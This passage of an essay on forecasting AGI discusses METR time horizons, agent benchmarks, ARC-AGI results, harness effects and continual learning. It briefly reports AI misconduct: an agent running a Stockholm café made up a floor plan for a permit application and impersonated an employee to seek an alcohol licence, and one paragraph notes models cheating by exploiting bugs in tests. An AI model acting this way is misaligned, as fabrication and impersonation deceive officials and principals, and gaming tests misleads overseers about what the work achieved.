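Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's measurements about whether AI will replace many knowledge workers. He notes that METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom carry severe consequences for a mistake. These are serious limits, and METR acknowledges them. But "almost nothing" is too strong, because the time horizons rose in the same period that programmers began handing substantial projects to AI. The measurements seem to reflect real ability at well-specified computer work,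 but they are much weaker evidence about other computer work.

### Work without a clear test

In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released about agents doing real work for their own staff. The agents had an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one.

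Part of the 33-fold gap comes from the people in the comparison. If experienced staff are ten times faster than METR's newcomers, only a three- or fourfold difference remains. The full gap would also close in about 20 months if the agents' horizon on real work doubled every four months. But Naam reports that the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

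Results for ordinary office software look better. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well agents operate a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulations, the new model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These are the company's own figures, and Astra is still more than a quarter short of a perfect score. But the score rose and the time per task fell by almost half between the two models, so the method hasn't obviously reached its limit.

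Progress on short professional assignments has been faster still. OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 occupations, with tasks written by people who have at least 14 years of experience. In September 2025, the best models beat the human answer about 40% of the time. Wiblin reports that by July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI models, which may be too generous to other models. The improvement is probably real, though, because AI graders had preferred the human answers less than a year earlier. But GDPval's tasks are separate and well specified, whereas an employee often has to find out what needs doing.

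Agents do much worse when they have to manage a whole project. AA-Briefcase gives them about a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of messy files and people who want different things. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business that starts with $500, the best models now finish with around $10,000, up from about $1,000 a year earlier. Vending-Bench 2 estimates that a good human player could make more than $60,000.

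Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of two real businesses, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied for permission to put tables outside. It also made up a floor plan for that application, impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs even though the café couldn't cook them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

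Many cafés run by people fail too, and two businesses are a tiny sample. Wiblin finds it notable that these two can operate at all. He thinks agents still fail at messy work, but no longer catastrophically, and that nobody can tell whether the gap between their performance on messy and clean tasks is growing or shrinking. The two kinds of work lack a common scale, so a 20% improvement on one can't be compared with a 10% improvement on the other.

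### Practice environments

The best argument that current methods lack general learning is how agents learn. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, so laboratories build or buy large numbers of practice environments. An environment might be a copy of an online shop where the agent has to refund a customer, and a program then checks the shop's records. Each environment simulates one kind of work, and general learning is supposed to make such simulators unnecessary.

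Code runs in a practice environment much as it would for a customer, which may be the main reason agents became good at programming first. Wiblin says METR and others have found that the amount of available feedback is the best predictor of where AI will improve fastest.

Most other work is harder to simulate. In Vending-Bench 2, the best strategy apparently involves selling only high-margin items and persuading suppliers to provide their goods for almost nothing. An agent that practised there could become very good at the simulation without becoming much better at running a real vending machine.

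A faulty score causes a similar problem. If training rewards every program that passes the tests, it also rewards an agent for exploiting a bug in them, unless the developer notices. One would expect such training to produce cheating like GPT-5.6 Sol's, although METR believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. A developer can fix software tests, but a café owner may need months to find out whether changing suppliers was good for the business, and may not be sure even then.

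The cost of building environments is probably less of an obstacle. As an invented example, suppose that each of 1,000 occupations needed 1,000 environments at $5,000 each. The total would be $5 billion, less than 1% of the roughly $600 billion that Wiblin expects the AI industry to invest in 2026. Even if the total were ten times higher, it would be only half of what companies had spent on self-driving cars by 2023. The argument that nobody could afford to automate occupations one at a time is therefore weaker for computer work than for driving, as long as someone can write a reliable score for each task.

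The number of environments needed depends on how far skills carry over to tasks that the model hasn't practised. Researchers could measure this by training a model in environments for some occupations and testing it on others. If the training raised success by 30 percentage points on the practised work and 24 points on the rest, a modest collection might be enough. If the gain on the rest were only 3 points, developers would need environments for nearly everything. Wiblin considers this one of the main unresolved questions in forecasting AGI, and notes that the laboratories may know the answer from their own experiments but haven't published it.

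The indirect evidence on transfer is mixed. Skills carry over within programming, since agents can work on private projects that weren't in their training. METR found that time horizons in several other fields were growing exponentially, as in software, though from very different levels. GDPval scores rose across many occupations. But developers may have trained their models on similar work in those fields, so the gains could come from that training rather than from transfer.

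Marcus expects transfer to remain weak. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail when a problem differs from their training data, and the café's mistakes fit his view better than its successes do. If he is right, training in more environments will give models more skills, but they will have the same trouble with tasks those skills don't cover. The steady improvement on messy tasks counts somewhat against his view, but it isn't fast or well measured enough to rule his view out.

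### Computer work and the four conditions

Agents handle edge cases best when they get a clear sign that something is wrong. A program that won't run usually produces an error message, and the agent can try again. An agent that orders eggs for a café without a cooker gets no such message. GPT-5 failed consistently on a third of tasks near its horizon, which also shows that it lacked something those tasks required. But later models have solved many more of METR's tasks without a publicly known change of method.

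The condition on task-specific data is closer to being met. Pre-training supplies most of an agent's knowledge, and a company can use an agent on unfamiliar code without first collecting thousands of examples. Reinforcement learning needs many problems with checkable answers, but nobody has to record experts solving them.

Agents don't meet the condition on simulators during training, but once trained, they can do many new tasks without a simulator. They have learned something general, like a person who practises in a flight simulator and can then fly a real aeroplane. It is uncertain how different the new tasks can be from the training tasks. In software they can be quite different, but the evidence so far is poor for running a business.

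The condition on engineering now looks much easier to meet than it did in 2023. Many programmers began to rely on agents about fifteen months after the preview of o1, whereas the first public driverless taxis took more than a decade of work. But programming was an unusually favourable case. AI companies prioritised it because it was easy to score, customers would pay for it and it helped their own research. They have put much less effort into training agents to run cafés, so the café's losses may reflect too little training as much as a missing algorithm.

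## The ARC-AGI puzzles

A system can be very good at a task without being good at learning. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, built a theory on this distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, he argued, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task, so skill alone reveals little about intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition, which *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes, also takes account of what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how hard it is to generalise from that practice. Chollet stated it in the mathematics of information theory, but roughly:

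intelligence ≈ (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

AlphaZero played 44 million games to master chess. Someone who plays passably after fifty games is far weaker at chess but, by Chollet's measure, a much better learner.

This is close to what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mean by general learning. Chollet also built a test for it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Every puzzle follows a different rule and typically comes with only three examples, so a learner that needs a huge dataset for each task should fail. Robot hardware, regulation and liability can't explain a failure, so ARC-AGI tests the claim about missing algorithms more directly than driving or radiology does.

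### One puzzle by hand

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. The solver has to work out how each input becomes its output, then apply the same rule to a new input, with two attempts allowed. In this invented example, digits stand for colours and 0 is the background:

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test

2 2 0 0     4 4 0 0     3 0 0 0     0 0 0 0     0 8 8 8
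2 0 0 0  →  4 0 0 0     0 0 6 6  →  0 0 3 3     0 0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0 4     0 0 0 0     0 0 6 6     0 0 3 3     5 5 0 0
```

From the first example, the rule could be "turn 2 into 4 and erase the single cell" or "the shape at the top left takes the colour of the shape at the bottom right, which disappears". The second example rules out both, since it contains no 2s or 4s and the shape that disappears is at the top left. "The larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, which disappears" fits both examples. In the test, this rule turns the three 8s into 5s and erases the original two 5s. A solver who relied on a rule about single cells would be stuck, because the test has no single cells.

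People find most of these puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The winning program in the first public contest, in 2020, scored about 20%.

### Harder puzzles, then games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles still use grids but require longer reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or work out from the examples what a symbol means. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the original, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the next version. Each puzzle was solved by at least two untrained people, so the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of them, though an average person might not solve them all.

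ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, click or undo, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. In one game, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and resemblances to existing games, and they rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

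The score depends on how few moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a moves, it scores

S = (h / a)²

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many moves as people gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the foundation stops it.

The baseline is the median number of moves among the testers who finished the level, so it excludes those who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

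### How quickly the scores rose

The table shows some of the main results. The competition and Gemini figures come from Chollet and colleagues, those for Claude Opus 5 from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's cost per game is the cost of the whole run divided by its 55 games.

| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost |
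|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 per puzzle |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 per puzzle |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 90.4% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | – |
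| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $475 per game |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | $342 per game |

The original ARC-AGI remained a serious challenge for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for a little over one, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* extrapolated the trend and suggested that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. Going by the more favourable of Astra's two scores, that took about two more months. At the end of October, EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both scores.

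The ARC-AGI-3 scores are not perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation changed its standard prompt after testing six models and did not retest them because that would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt encouraged models to pass notes to themselves from one move to the next. This could have raised later scores, but it is unlikely to account for most of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

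Astra also costs much more than a person. The foundation paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so Astra's cheaper run in the table cost about 27 times as much. At the $25 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, a person's ten-minute attempt would cost about $4, and Astra's run would cost about 80 times as much.

### Why Astra has two scores

A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is ordinary software that gives the model the grid, passes its move to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model receives before its next move.

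OpenAI looked into harnesses in July because GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The analysis is by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, presumably the OpenAI employee who co-wrote the 2023 essay. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. At each turn, the model could see a list of recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

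The two scores for Astra reflect the same difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. Better memory helped more than longer thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from a fuller record of the game.

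Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW rightly objects, since the figures come from different harnesses, but that doesn't make the 99.9% illegitimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI published its July results, Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark are off limits but general settings available to every customer are fair. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter is the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

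### The methods behind the gains

The biggest change was reasoning at length, which developers teach mainly by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A reasoning model can propose a rule for a puzzle, check it against the examples, and try another if it fails. The extra length isn't always useful. Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle from the original set with 96 reasoning tokens (pieces of text), while its Deep Think version used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

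A more formal method is to write each guess as a program and run it on the examples. If the program gets any of them wrong, the solver changes it or tries another. The 2020 winner did this by brute force, combining operations from a hand-written library. Newer systems have a language model write the programs and improve the most promising ones over many rounds. A similar approach works for games. ARC Prize gave its first 2026 milestone prize for open-source players to The Duck, a small language model that treats each game as a coding problem. Its developers found that hand-made tools made it worse.

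Test-time training works on the network's weights instead. The developer takes a trained network and, for each new puzzle, trains it a little further on that puzzle's examples before asking for an answer. With two examples and starting weights θ, one step is

θ_puzzle = θ + η · ∇[ log p(output₁ | input₁) + log p(output₂ | input₂) ]

Rotating the grids and swapping the colours can turn two examples into hundreds of variations. The winners of the 2024 and 2025 competitions used this method. The 2025 winner, NVARC, also trained its network in advance on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

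The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only 7 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth as many as NVARC's network. It holds a puzzle x, a current answer y and a kind of numerical scratchpad z. The network repeats two operations:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times

y ← f(y, z)

The network thus computes for a while, revises its answer, and starts again from the revised answer, for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters, and starts each puzzle with random weights. It looks for the shortest description of that puzzle using only gradient descent, and scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1.

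Program search is much older than the 2023 essay, and test-time training is ordinary gradient descent applied during inference, rather than only beforehand. The tiny recursive networks are the strongest candidates for new algorithms, but they score far below the large language models, and there is no public evidence that the record-setting models use them.

Reasoning is the stronger case for a breakthrough. Chollet and colleagues compare the invention and scaling of reasoning with those of the transformer. The puzzle results support the comparison, because language models without reasoning still did poorly on the original ARC-AGI in March 2026, after years of further scaling. This suggests that an algorithm had been missing. But o3 was already a reasoning model when it scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores rose above 90% over the next fourteen months, and nobody has announced a further invention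 behind the rise.

### Learning or practice

Chollet has long been sceptical of language models. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls his remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because the industry had become too focused on these models. In January 2026, he and his colleagues still thought that AI reasoning depended on knowledge of the subject in a way that human reasoning does not, and that AGI needed new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge.

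*ARC-AGI-3* attributes the high scores on the first two versions to training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of them, check the answers, and train the model on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles are then new to the model only in a weak sense, because it has practised on close relatives of nearly all of them. As evidence, the paper cites a transcript in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta, although the prompt gave only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI.

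That transcript is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but weaker evidence that practice explains the score. A person who had done a thousand of these puzzles would know the colours too, but would still have to find each new rule. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes a more direct check, testing whether a model that solves a puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related problems. For example, someone who understands the puzzle above could make up another one like it.

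The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make practice less useful. It published only 25 games and kept 110 private, which are harder and use mostly different mechanics. Early results seemed to confirm that models could not learn new games. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays. The models often noticed what a key did without understanding what it was for, or mistook an unfamiliar game for Tetris or Frogger. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves because a wrong theory happened to work, then kept using that theory and failed the second level.

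Four months later, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapter, and 51.7% fewer on average. Practice could explain this only if it carried over to the private games, which designers had deliberately made unlike the public ones. That is possible. The foundation released its first preview games in July 2025, so developers had more than a year to build similar games, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained Astra. But preparation had transferred badly before. A harness that researchers at Duke University built around three public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. If Astra did practise on similar games, it learned something much more general from them.

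People who think Astra really learns new games have to explain why models seemed unable to do so in the spring. Part of the explanation is that the scoring makes steady improvement look like a sudden leap. A model scores 4% if it uses five times as many moves as a human, 25% if it uses twice as many, and 100% if it uses the same number. The foundation also found that once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so scores tend to be either very low or very high.

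The early harness also made models look worse. The foundation had argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that neither the format in which models receive the grid nor the software interface was holding them back. OpenAI's July experiment contradicts the claim about the interface, and *DiG-bench* (2026) casts some doubt on the claim about the format. *DiG-bench* rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then needed an average of 29 steps per level, against 47 for people. The same model had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 itself. The text versions may be easier, because some of the games' logic is spatial and was lost in the rewriting. Even so, a score below 1% in March was poor evidence that models lacked an algorithm for learning rules.

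The concern about computation is harder to dismiss. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in the game but not the computation between them, and Astra can consider far more possibilities before each move than a person would. It therefore learns efficiently from experience, which is how Chollet defined intelligence, but does not use money efficiently. The expense matters for whether transformative AGI arrives by 2043, but a high price is a different problem from a missing algorithm, and developers have often brought prices down.

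ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could finish the games, but it now calls Astra a "step-function change". It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

Gary Marcus also calls Astra a genuine advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he sees its game notes as a vindication of his view that AI needs symbolic models of the world. Astra writes these notes in its own shorthand, recording the lengths of mechanisms, the positions of controls and the order of planned moves. The foundation did not give models a code interpreter in its main tests, though it can't see what runs behind a company's interface. If Astra had no hidden tools, a neural network invented and used the symbols itself, which suggests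 that symbolic reasoning may not need a separate kind of system. Marcus says the key unknown is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks.

### ARC-AGI and the four conditions

Every ARC-AGI-3 game is an edge case in the sense that its rules are new to the player, and Astra handles nearly all the games. This is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that current neural networks can't deal with unfamiliar situations. But an ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player when a level is complete, and a wrong move does little harm. A driverless car at an unlit junction gets no such signal and can't experiment.

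Astra doesn't need a dataset for each game, because it learns from a few dozen moves. It may not meet the condition on data for the whole family of games, since OpenAI may have trained it on thousands of similar ones. Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in OpenAI's announcement that Astra is also a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments, but this describes learning within a game and doesn't count any earlier training on similar games.

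Astra meets the condition on simulators by writing its own when given a place to run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. Needing a simulator is much less of an obstacle for a model that can write one, at least where the rules are as simple and regular as in these games.

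The condition on engineering is the easiest to judge. The adapter's settings were general features of OpenAI's products, and nobody had to write software for each game. The Duck's developers found that such software got in the way. Driverless cars and factory robots are different, because engineers still do much of the work of adapting them to a new place.

However, Astra stores what it learns about a game only in its notes and the conversation record. Its weights don't change, so it would start the same game the next day as a beginner unless someone gave it the notes. A person in a new job has to remember what they learn for years and build on it.

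## Learning from few examples and after training ends

GPT-6 Astra learns new games quickly, but only after an enormous amount of training, and what it learns doesn't last. People start with far less data and keep learning all their lives. Researchers who think AGI needs new algorithms often point to one or both of these differences.

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Continual learning is acquiring lasting skills and facts from experience after the main training ends. A new employee needs both, though a system could have either without the other.

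### The words a child hears

Children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, according to the estimate used in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). That comes to 26 to 91 million by age 13, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) puts the total below 100 million. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same study to between 100 million and 1 billion, so the usual figure could be up to ten times too low.

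Meta's open model Llama 3 70B makes a convenient comparison. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel divides the storage its weights take up by the number of tokens in its pre-training, and gets 0.075 bits per token. The model has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the number of training tokens is

70 × 10⁹ × 16 / 0.075 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³

or 15 trillion. An English word takes about 1.3 tokens on average, so this is equivalent to roughly 11.5 trillion words, about 115,000 times as many as a child who hears 100 million. With the highest estimate for the child, the ratio is still about 11,500.

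This comparison is unfair because Llama 3 also learned a great deal of law, chemistry and programming that no 13-year-old knows. The BabyLM Challenge is a fairer test of language learning. Its contestants train models on at most 100 million words, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first round's winners outperformed models trained on trillions. Networks may need even less data to start connecting words with things. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong, 2025) describes a network that learned to match words to what they refer to from 61 hours of recordings of what one child saw and heard. Vong then got similar results with recordings from other children. These networks are far from being able to hold a conversation, but they show that gradient descent can learn some of what a child learns from the amount of data a child gets.

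Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in for 1,841 children. In his model, the odds that a child of age t says a given word grow as

odds ∝ t^κ

If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1. Frank's estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A child with a 20% chance of saying a certain word at 20 months would have about a 41% chance at 22 months if κ were 10.6, but only 22% if κ were 1. When Frank trained small GPT-2 language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, their κ stayed around 1.

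The children's acceleration may come partly from brains that mature and process speech faster, and partly from learning how to learn, since a child who knows most of the words in a sentence can often guess the last one. Frank's evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, so it can't separate these causes. His tests of GPT-2, an old design, measured what it had stored in its weights, and current models are much better at learning from a prompt.

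### What evolution and the senses add

One reply is that humans don't start from nothing, because evolution did their pre-training. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs of up to two bits each, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. Llama 3's weights take up 140 gigabytes. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it would be only about half a percent the size of those weights. Dwarkesh Patel concludes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that evolution more likely found good settings and objectives for learning than supplied the knowledge.

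If Patel is right that evolution found a better learning procedure that engineers don't know, the evolution reply doesn't help much against Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who think such a procedure is what's missing.

Counting sensory input makes a bigger difference. Patel guesses that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, but tens to hundreds of billions if we include sights, sounds and touch. At 100 billion, Llama 3's training set would be only 150 times as large as a person's. A LessWrong forum post, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, argues that sensory experience plausibly matches or exceeds the data of the largest models. There is no agreed way to convert sensory experience into tokens, because much of it is repetitive, such as repeated views of the same bedroom.

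The best evidence against this reply comes from blind people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, recalls in a comment on the post that vision makes up more than 99% of the data going to the brain, though he hadn't checked the figure and says that how to calculate it is controversial. But people blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, so the volume of visual data can't be what makes people intelligent. A blind child still picks things up, drops them and asks questions. If experience outside language matters, it may be because children choose what to do next and see or feel the result.

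A third reply is that brains are simply bigger than today's networks, and that bigger networks need less data. Developers often describe a language model's loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. In the best-known fit, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. When a developer divides a computing budget between N and D in the best way, the parameter term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term. The data term could then be 1.82 times as large for the same loss, so the data could shrink to

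1.82^(−1/0.28) ≈ 0.12

of its former amount. Patel makes the same argument and rounds the saving to about tenfold. Developers can also go over the same text up to four times, which works almost as well as having four times as much.

Suppose, generously, that these savings multiply to about 34-fold. If we count only language, Llama 3 had 75,000 times as much data as a person, so a gap of about 2,200-fold remains. If we count 100 billion sensory tokens, the remaining gap is only about fourfold. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on whether sensory data counts, and the abilities of blind people suggest that most of it shouldn't. However, the formula describes networks trained in the usual way. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) speculatively proposes training oversized networks at very high learning rates to make them generalise more like people.

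Ordinary improvements in training also save data. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which a network learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast after first being trained on 160 million tokens of artificial grid patterns. In another, a model wrote new documents based on pairs of related ones in its training data. This gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text.

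### After the model has had its childhood

None of these replies explains why a trained model needs so much data to learn each additional skill. Patel says companies hire hundreds of specialists per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and a model then attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times. A person with a general education doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

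Reinforcement learning is slow partly because a score contains little information. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on the longest chains of reasoning. A person who fails at a long job can usually learn more from it, because they can often tell which decision went wrong.

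Better data seems to have contributed more to recent progress than models that learn better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired training recipes with public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They tested only pre-training, with tiny computing budgets and fairly easy benchmarks, so the balance may differ in the largest models.

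Byrnes proposes a comparison that allows for all of a teenager's earlier experience. Any known learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years to watch videos, read and explore virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm would learn to drive this way, and that if one could, somebody would have done it already, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The LessWrong post's author replies that a much larger version of an existing system, with about two years of varied driving, might learn to drive as well as a person, and puts the chance at 60%. But he agrees a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. The two mostly disagree about how exotic those ideas will be.

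Poor sample efficiency may matter less commercially than scientifically, because a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. That works for common tasks such as writing a spreadsheet formula, but not for knowledge that exists only in one firm or skills that nobody can practise in a simulator.

### Temporary learning and lasting learning

Language models learn quickly from a prompt. A model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or new software after reading its manual. The network stores intermediate results for every token it has read in a temporary memory, the key-value cache, and uses them as it writes. Its weights don't change, so what it learned is lost when the session ends unless the text or the cache is saved.

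By Patel's figures, Llama 3 uses 320 kilobytes of this memory for each token in the prompt, about 35 million times the 0.075 bits of weights it has for each token of training data. The model may learn quickly from a prompt because it can store the prompt in detail, without having to fit those details into its weights alongside everything learned in training.

Training the weights on new material makes the learning last, but it can damage what the network learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even in a network with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally and settles at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 4. The second input is zero, so training on B changes only w₁, which rises to 4. The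 network now gets B right, but its output for A has gone from 2 to 5.

The network was large enough for both tasks, since the weights 4 and −2 would solve both A and B. Training on B alone failed to preserve A because it didn't penalize errors on A. If an engineer alternates between the two examples, gradient descent finds the weights that solve both.

Developers do the same on a larger scale when they mix old data with new. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it has 64 million values, but if B is 8,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 8,000, they have only 128,000 in total. Removing BA restores the old model exactly. LoRA works well for small adjustments but, according to Transformer,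 can't handle larger changes of skill.

Forgetting isn't always permanent. The technology company Cognizant trained a model on a new task using evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to the weights and favours those that help. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) reports that accuracy on a test of common sense fell by 8 percentage points early in training and then almost fully recovered. The company also reduced forgetting by restraining how far the weights could move. These results cover fine-tuning on particular tasks, which is much easier than learning through years of varied work.

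### Why experienced workers are worth more

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel argued that people are useful mainly because they improve on the job. He said he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models did these jobs passably from the start but never got better. His human editors kept noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, and became extremely good at their work.

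Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then sending them away and writing instructions for the next. Nobody will play well by reading the instructions, however good they become. Written notes also lose information. He found that the coding agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement because its summary of earlier work had left out why the improvement was made.

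He thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped in 2025. He also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In December 2025, he told Dwarkesh Podcast readers that laboratories would probably release a partial form of continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

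In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel writes that if models will soon learn on the job, the laboratories' current practice of training them beforehand on every piece of office software is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. But a laboratory could still profit from such training for several years before a better method replaced it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that companies hadn't turned it into an easy product. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from each correction, but that both gaps were matters of degree and were shrinking. He also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle in most work. In 2025, for instance, programming agents failed more often because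 they got confused than because they couldn't learn on the job. Their later success without continual learning supports him on this point.

### Long prompts, notes and frequent retraining

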